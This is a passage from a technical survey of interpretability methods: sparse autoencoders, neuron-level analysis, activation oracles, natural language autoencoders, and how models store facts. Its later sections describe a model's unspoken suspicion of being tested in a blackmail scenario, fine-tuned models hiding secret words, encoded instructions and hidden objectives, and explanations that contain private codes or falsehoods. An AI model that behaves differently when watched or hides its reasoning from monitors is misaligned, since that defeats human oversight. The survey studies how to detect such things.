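If a network has one true set of features, two SAEs trained on it should find roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. Because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs features one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They called a feature shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

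Two training runs shared 42% of their 32,768 features on Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 on the much larger Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865, but the closest feature in the other dictionary was an unrelated one for fragments of words. A single dictionary therefore leaves out concepts that another run would have found, so an auditor can't take a concept's absence from it as evidence that the model lacks the concept. A mismatch between two models' dictionaries also doesn't show that the models differ, which is one reason to train a joint dictionary on both.

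Later work suggests that the missing features matter less than these percentages imply. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. The matching also compared only decoder vectors. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

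The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their explanations mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Deleting unstable features from the reconstruction did much less harm than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. So the region is a property of the model, but how it is divided into features depends partly on the training run.

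### Dictionaries of random networks

Even a stable feature may not reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model explain a sample of 100 features from each SAE, then scored the explanations by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was wider in small models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, so the network could not recognise repeated words.

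As with the sentiment probes on BERT, the cause is probably that random weights still keep words distinct. An SAE can pick those words out, and a language model can easily explain a feature that responds to a single word. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct tokens activate each feature. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

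A high interpretability score shows that someone can describe when a feature is active, but it is not evidence that the feature came from training.

### Detection and steering

SAEs could be useful without being a unique or complete description of a model. But for detecting a known property, probes are an alternative that takes little compute, and SAEs have mostly failed to outperform them. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs did no better than ordinary logistic regression over 113 classification tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on downstream tasks. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt unlike the training data, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

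Early results on steering were also poor. The AxBench benchmark measures whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a method can't make up for poor fluency by mentioning the concept often. In the original 2025 study, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and asking the model to include the concept worked best.

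Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the problem was the original study's labels, which a language model had written. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights. Prompting still did better.

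This is good evidence that some SAE features have the effects their labels suggest. It is weaker evidence about how the methods compare, because the LoRA score came from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because they were simpler. The improvement also depended on tags that people had written, since the researchers needed labels to choose which directions to use, even though the SAE had found those directions without them.

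### The return to single neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had abandoned neurons because of a misreading. The standard example of superposition came from the image model InceptionV1, where Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car detector that seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons. If this were superposition, later neurons should recover the car signal from that combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network does this, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

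The essay also describes a test of whether networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space. If they do, a smaller network should contain more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts instead. For example, a smaller version might have a single neuron for all cars where a larger one had a neuron for each kind. The original model's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. In a version with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

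For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in most current language models can take both positive and negative values, so the audits cover each sign, or "pole", separately. By their estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% have two related jobs. Between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

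A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

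*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows programme, examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its effect may be simple even when many different things activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

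Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Knowledge of a fact was still spread out, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get it wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

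The 1% figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because they measure different things. The "John" neuron passes Shone and Dunlap's test because it contributes one concept at a time, but someone who sorted its triggers by subject might count two jobs. Shone and Dunlap's result also depends on the lens, which averages Jacobians over many positions in text, some of which add a lot of noise (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A lens designed to find concepts that a model can verbalise may also miss those it can't.

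Neurons come with the model, so using them requires no dictionary training and avoids the seed problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

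### Where neurons and dictionaries disagree

Dictionaries and neurons overlap considerably. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the later layers, these copies typically made up about half of all feature activity. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds, with a million features each, each pair shared only about 22,000 features, close to the 20,480 neuron poles in the layer. Nearly half of the shared features were copies of neurons. In the comparison of Jacobians, the copies alone matched the real layer as well as the whole transcoder did.

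*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits directly through neurons and found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski add that a model reduced to its most active neurons, with a small learned correction, predicts the original model's output better than transcoders do. Transcoders still reconstruct the layer's activations more accurately, so part of what they learn seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

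Dictionaries do better than neurons on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, 1,500 in all, taken from web text. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to its phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Yet both had scored well as classifiers, which again shows that a good classification score is weak evidence of what a unit stands for.

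The main dispute is about weak activations. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when only their strongest activations are considered, but noticeably harder over their full range. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific parts, describes a neuron in the small model Gemma 3 270M that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and another that responds to passages on chemistry, biology and software. Goodfire replies that weak activations hardly matter, since Tigges and colleagues could delete most of them with little effect.

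That result came from one model, and results from some other models are less favourable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The Qwen model had needed 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts. The Gemma 3 models, which have no separate experts, needed from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, so activations well below the strongest still affect the output. Although the share fell with size, the largest Gemma model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Each of those neurons may well be readable, but explaining a single prediction requires reading many more of them.

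## Language models trained to describe activations

Probes return a score, and neurons and dictionary features need labels before anyone can read them. A more direct approach is to give an activation to a language model and have it write a description in ordinary sentences. The description can mention things no researcher thought to look for. But language models also write fluent sentences that are false, and nobody can check a description by looking at the activation itself.

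### Placing an activation in a prompt

Once a language model has looked up its token vectors, it only does arithmetic on them, so a vector from another source can replace one of them. A researcher can run a model on one text, copy an activation, write a second prompt with a placeholder such as "?", and overwrite the placeholder's vector with the copied one. The model then processes the activation as if it belonged to a word in the second prompt.

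Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, made this into a general method that needs no training. If h(i, ℓ) is the activation at position i and layer ℓ of the original run, and h\*(i\*, ℓ\*) is the placeholder's vector in the second run, the operation is

h\*(i\*, ℓ\*) ← f(h(i, ℓ)).

The function f can leave the activation unchanged or translate it for a different model. The second prompt determines what kind of information is extracted. "The capital of ? is" tests whether the model can name a country's capital from the activation, while "cat → cat; 7 → 7; ? →" encourages it to repeat the word the activation represents. The older logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation by the model's final matrix to get scores for the next token, is a special case of this method that sends the activation straight to the last layer.

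Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the method to track how a model processed the phrase "Alexander the Great". Activations from the earliest layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, those from slightly later layers produced the Great Depression, and those from layers after that produced Alexander. On 12 tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, the method clearly outperformed trained probes on six and roughly matched them on five. They also point out that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the output shows what a model can derive from the activation, which may be more than the activation contains. This limit applies to all the methods below.

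### Activation oracles

An ordinary model has had no practice at reading inserted activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned models to do it, building on earlier work by Pan and colleagues. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the inspected model that answers questions about that model's activations. Its prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Near the start of the network, the method adds each activation v to the placeholder's own vector h:

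h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The vector v / ‖v‖ has length 1, so the added part is always as long as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the method shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size, and this step puts them all on the same scale as h.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

1. Questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as what tone it has to adopt, with activations from the conversation as the only evidence.
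2. Yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets.
3. Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in a text.

The third kind made up about 60% of the training data and needs no labels, because any text supplies the answers. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 GPU-hours on H100s, and training one with 70 billion took 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200s.

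Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that had learned something in fine-tuning not mentioned in their prompts. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the models before fine-tuning. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a model followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle did only slightly better than earlier methods (59% against 52%). Across four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used model internals, and on three they also beat methods that rely on prompting.

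Another test used models trained on the biographies of 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to state a fact about that person, such as their favourite food. Open models answered correctly about 5% of the time without oracle training and about 14% with it. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence, since they were not trained to express doubt.

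### The natural language autoencoder

Oracles learn mostly from questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that learns to describe activations without such answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is built broadly like a sparse autoencoder, but uses English text in place of a list of features.

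An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the inspected model. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted in place of one special token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor takes only those paragraphs as input. It consists of the inspected model's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map with an offset, and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

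Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the method begins with a warm start. Researchers cut passages of text off at random points and save the inspected model's activation at the last token. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads each passage and summarizes the information a language model would need at that point to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The summaries are educated guesses about what the activation contains, because Opus is given the text but not the activation.

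Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward, then replaces imitation. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions z of an activation h.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate AR(z).
3. Each description receives the reward −‖h − AR(z)‖², which is higher when the estimate is closer.
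4. The verbalizer's weights change so that descriptions with better rewards become more likely. A penalty limits how far its writing can drift.
5. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the same error directly.

Both models therefore work to minimise the average error

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

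where h̄ is the average activation. Always answering with the average gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ (an invented figure) and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have helped explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's text contained references to Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

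Researchers can also use the descriptions to steer the model, which gives some evidence that the model uses what they describe. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two estimates to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead.

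Training and running these models takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning alone occupied 16 H100 processors for a day and a half, or nearly 600 processor-hours. Describing one activation then takes about 500 tokens of output, whereas a probe needs one dot product. Describing every token therefore becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

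Developers test how a model behaves before releasing it, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Testers usually learn that a model suspects a test only if it says so in writing. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who is about to have it replaced is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning in one run never mentioned a test. However, the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

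Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that ought to make it more or less suspicious that it was being tested, and checked whether the NLA's output changed accordingly. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and had another language model look for references to a test in the NLA's descriptions. They flagged a transcript if they found at least one such reference.

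| Comparison | Result for transcripts flagged by the NLA |
|---|---|
| Tests against real use | Over 5% flagged in 10 of 16 tests, including 7 in which the model never wrote of being tested; 2 of 50 (4%) flagged in real coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from the idea of a test | More flagged with steering towards it and fewer with steering away, in all 6 tests |
| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | The same number or fewer flagged in all 11 tests, though several differences were within noise |

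Both flagged coding sessions were about designing tests, so even these may not have been errors. The steering result is weaker support than its consistency suggests, because steering adds a vector for "this is a test" to the NLA's input activations. The result shows that the NLA can detect that vector, which may differ from the model's own representation of being tested. The comparison with real use avoids this problem, but the NLA could be responding to the format of a standard exam question. The grader had instructions to ignore descriptions that mention only a task's format, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

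Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as degrees of belief. If the NLA flags 20% of transcripts, that does not mean the model is 20% sure it is being tested, and the figure would change if more or fewer than 50 tokens were sampled. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. They therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests. They add that a linear probe might also detect unspoken awareness.

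### How much of the text is true

Some claims in an NLA's descriptions are about the text the model was reading, so a reader with the text can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check these claims for the NLA trained on Opus 4.6. The text supported 64% of claims about general themes, 28% of claims about named people, places or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean royal history, for example, the NLA named a historical chronicle that the passage did not mention. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes. Reconstruction improved during training, but the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout.

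These rates don't measure how often the NLA is right about what the model is planning or suspects. Auditors most want to know this, but they have no text to check it against. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that gives further reason for caution. In August 2026, researchers used Anthropic's published code to train two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. They told Claude to write false summaries for the warm start of one of them. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Another model then judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text.

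| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up almost equal on the measure that training optimises. But fewer than 1% of one NLA's claims were true, and reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA less truthful than it had been after its warm start.

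In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, because a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements that vary with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training does not push the model to remove them.

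The researchers suggest two ways mostly false text could carry so much information. First, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last words correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and those words may be enough. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary systematically with the passage, and the reconstructor may learn to decode them. This would resemble subliminal learning, where one model picks up another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data.

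The results come from a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims but had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA, so a higher FVE does not show which of two NLAs is more truthful.

### Why reconstruction does not require truth

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee text that a reader will understand correctly. Let π be a rule that swaps words consistently, for example "cat" with "dog". Suppose a new verbalizer writes π(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and a new reconstructor AR′ undoes the swap before doing its work, so that AR′(z) = AR(π⁻¹(z)). Then

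AR′(π(z)) = AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z).

One part undoes the change made by another, as in a rotated network. All reconstructions and scores therefore stay the same, but a reader now sees "dog" in the text when the activation concerns a cat.

The warm start makes such a complete swap unlikely in practice, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, identifies a more ordinary problem in the published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured

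reconstruction score of the original text − reconstruction score of the changed text.

Only about 2% of 1,517 claims showed a difference large enough to count. This is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive; a related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score also held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject of a description and very little on its details.

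Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly, and private codes did appear. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on certain false statements in the verbalizer's output. A second reconstructor that had not been trained on that verbalizer's output made little use of the false statements but still responded to the true ones. Comparing two reconstructors this way can therefore reveal a private code.

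In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can contain enough to identify the right activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Chalnev (2026), who independently invented much the same method, gives an example in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Of 1,000 activations, the correct one was closest to the reconstructor's output in 95.7% of cases. Yet when the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description was of Sarah giving away marbles.

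Denamganaï tested the NLA's descriptions by having a language model choose between a true account of a conversation and close variants with one or two false details. From a baseline with mismatched evidence, reading the NLA's description closed 12% of the gap to a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. Reading the conversation itself closed 92% to 100%. The NLA's descriptions were much more useful when the wrong answers were accounts of other conversations.

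An auditor who has the conversation can tell what it was about without an NLA, so Denamganaï also tested something the conversation does not settle, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood similarly found that probes beat the NLA's text by 0.06 to 0.28 AUROC at detecting whether an influence had changed the answer. Adding a sentence saying that the influence had changed the answer improved the reconstruction no more than adding its negation, so training did not reward the verbalizer for reporting it.

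In these cases, the information was in the activation, but the verbalizer left it out. Chalnev found the same with simple multiplication. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe read the first digit from the activation with 100% accuracy. The descriptions never contained the full answer and included the right first digit only about half the time.

### Answers from the describing model's own knowledge

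A correct description may still reveal nothing about the inspected model. The describing model has learned many facts about the world, so if it can recover the input text from the activation, it can answer most questions without any other information from the inspected model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues first raised this objection in September 2025 in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They repeated earlier tests in which the describing model receives an activation and must supply a related fact, such as a country's currency. A model trained in much the same way as an oracle was right 64% of the time in the tests with Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary Llama model was equally accurate when given the text and no activation, while Patchscopes was right 38% of the time.

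To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the inspected model, but not the describing model, facts about invented people. They made three versions of the biographies. In the first, people's attributes fitted their names; for example, someone with an Italian-sounding name came from Italy. The trained describer named the right country 72% of the time. In the second, the attributes were shuffled among the people, and the trained describer's accuracy fell to 3%. In the third, both names and attributes were made up, and neither describing method got any answers right, although the inspected model had learned the facts.

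They then did the reverse, giving the made-up facts only to the describing model. A faithful description of the inspected model's activations could not have contained these facts, but the trained describing model still answered with them in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute.

Li and colleagues worked with describers that had narrower training than Karvonen's oracles, and the objection does not explain some later results as easily. The oracles improved from about 5% to 14% on shuffled biographies they had never seen. In the Taboo test, the oracle could not have known the secret word, which the inspected model learned in fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the difference between the activations of Taboo models and those of the original model, and recovered the word for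 most of the Taboo models. These results show that describers can read facts from activations, at least facts learned in fine-tuning. The objection is stronger when the describer and the inspected model share the relevant knowledge. For instance, when an NLA helped an AI agent find a model's hidden objective, the verbalizer had started as a copy of that model.

### Oracles on safety tasks

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) examined the published oracles for Qwen3 models on problems closer to those of a real audit. Nearly half of the answers (49.4%) were too vague to be wrong. For example, when asked what a model was uncertain about, an oracle would often answer that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem. More specific answers were often invented. While one model worked out how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan,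 the oracle said the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

Many of the correct answers only repeated words from the text near the activation, which is unsurprising, since most of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words. Three further tasks ruled out this shortcut:

- The oracle had to name the answer to an arithmetic problem just before the model gave it. It produced the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem was.
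- It had to detect when a model had changed its answer to agree with the user and had then written a justification that did not mention the user. Its AUROC was at most 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but on its own training data, which flatters it.
- It had to tell whether a model was missing information needed to solve a puzzle. When the same words appeared in a run with the information and a run without it, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

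The researchers also asked oracles about political topics on which Qwen models withhold facts. The oracles revealed the facts at least as readily with no activation inserted, so the answers could have come from their own weights. Oracles were better at detecting slight changes to the activations. When the researchers steered a model weakly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure before the model's own text showed any difference. This may help explain the good results on fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning can also add a consistent vector to the activations.

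The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every future evaluation include tasks that cannot be solved from nearby text and a run without activations. The researchers think the faults can be fixed. They suggest training oracles on the inspected model's own reasoning and on a wider range of safety problems, and training them to admit when they do not know.

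*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries some of these repairs. Its oracles are trained on text that the inspected model wrote, with questions about what the model writes next, so that they cannot answer by repeating the words just before. The new oracles were modestly less vague and invented slightly less. The researchers also found that part of the earlier failure came from the scoring. On a test for answers that flatter the user, the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. Its AUROC was 0.83 when the researchers compared the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" instead of using its stated answer.

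Repeated sampling also helps. On the Taboo test, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When the researchers drew ten answers for each activation and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were correct, but about four in five cases had no accepted answer. Dingeto's repair instead trains the inspected model further to keep chosen facts readable by a linear probe, which can then check a description's claims about those facts. This works only for facts the developer chose in advance, so it loses the main advantage of a free description.

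## Reading and locating knowledge in the weights themselves

The methods described so far rely on activations, which change with the input, whereas the weights hold everything a model has learned. Researchers can estimate how much a set of weights can hold, but they disagree about whether a particular fact has a location that can be found. Reading what fine-tuning changed is easier, provided the original model is available.

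### How much weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models on biographies of invented people, so that they knew exactly how much information the data contained. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date (67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), major (100) and employer (263). Writing down one person's facts therefore takes

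log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits,

plus a few more for the name. From how well each trained model predicted the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li worked out the smallest number of bits it must have stored, and divided this by its number of weights, or parameters.

Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when they had seen each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit after 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about one person take up about 24 parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Junk in the training data reduced storage more than rounding did. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored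 one twentieth as much of the useful knowledge, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens instead of facts. They define what a model θ̂ has memorised about data x as the number of bits it saves when someone compresses x:

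memorised bits = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂).

Here H is the length of the shortest description, and θ is a reference model that captures only the general patterns in such data. Subtracting what θ predicts separates memorisation from generalisation. For example, a model that can add can get a particular sum right without having memorised it. Random strings have no general patterns, so any reduction a model makes in their description length is memorisation. This reduction levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

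These figures depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement on random labels with a different family of transformers and got about 0.78 bits per parameter. In all three studies, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from how many facts they store.

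### Memorised facts that questions do not reach

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) distinguishes extraction, in which a model outputs part of its training data, from memorisation, which covers any way of reconstructing that data from the model. If a model can recite a passage, the passage must be in its weights, but a model that fails to produce a fact may still have memorised it.

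In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people, until it predicted the start of each fact with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it about the other half. It answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. Larger models, longer training and other fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem. When the training data contained five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

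Probes showed why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could predict a person's employer perfectly from the activation just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time from earlier positions, including the one right after the person's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding birth date, city, university and major rather than from the person's name, so a question that gave only the name lacked the information it needed. The only fact it could often give was the birth date, which always came straight after the name, and it got that right 33% of the time. In the model trained on varied biographies, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

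This knowledge is more deeply hidden than the kind Gekhman and colleagues found, where a probe could pick out the right answer from the activations, because here the name alone does not bring the fact into the activations. An auditor who questions a model, or probes its activations while it answers, could therefore miss facts that its weights contain. Adding questions and answers to the original training data also helped, raising accuracy to 86.6% even with single biographies, so what an auditor can find depends partly on the developer's training choices.

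### Feed-forward layers as memories

A common hypothesis is that transformers keep facts in their feed-forward layers. Each layer's second matrix, W, multiplies the vector of hidden neuron activations, k, to give the layer's output, v = Wk. One can see W as a memory that retrieves the value v for the key k. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) A single matrix can approximately store many pairs if training finds a W for which Wkᵢ ≈ vᵢ for all of them.

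*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) traces this view to work by Geva and colleagues, and cites later experiments on reading and editing these layers as strong evidence for it. But a transformer can store facts without feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's models that lacked them came close to the same 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find which layers a model uses when it recalls a fact. The method, described in the first section, involves adding noise and restoring activations. For example, adding noise to "Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" usually stops the model from answering "Seattle".

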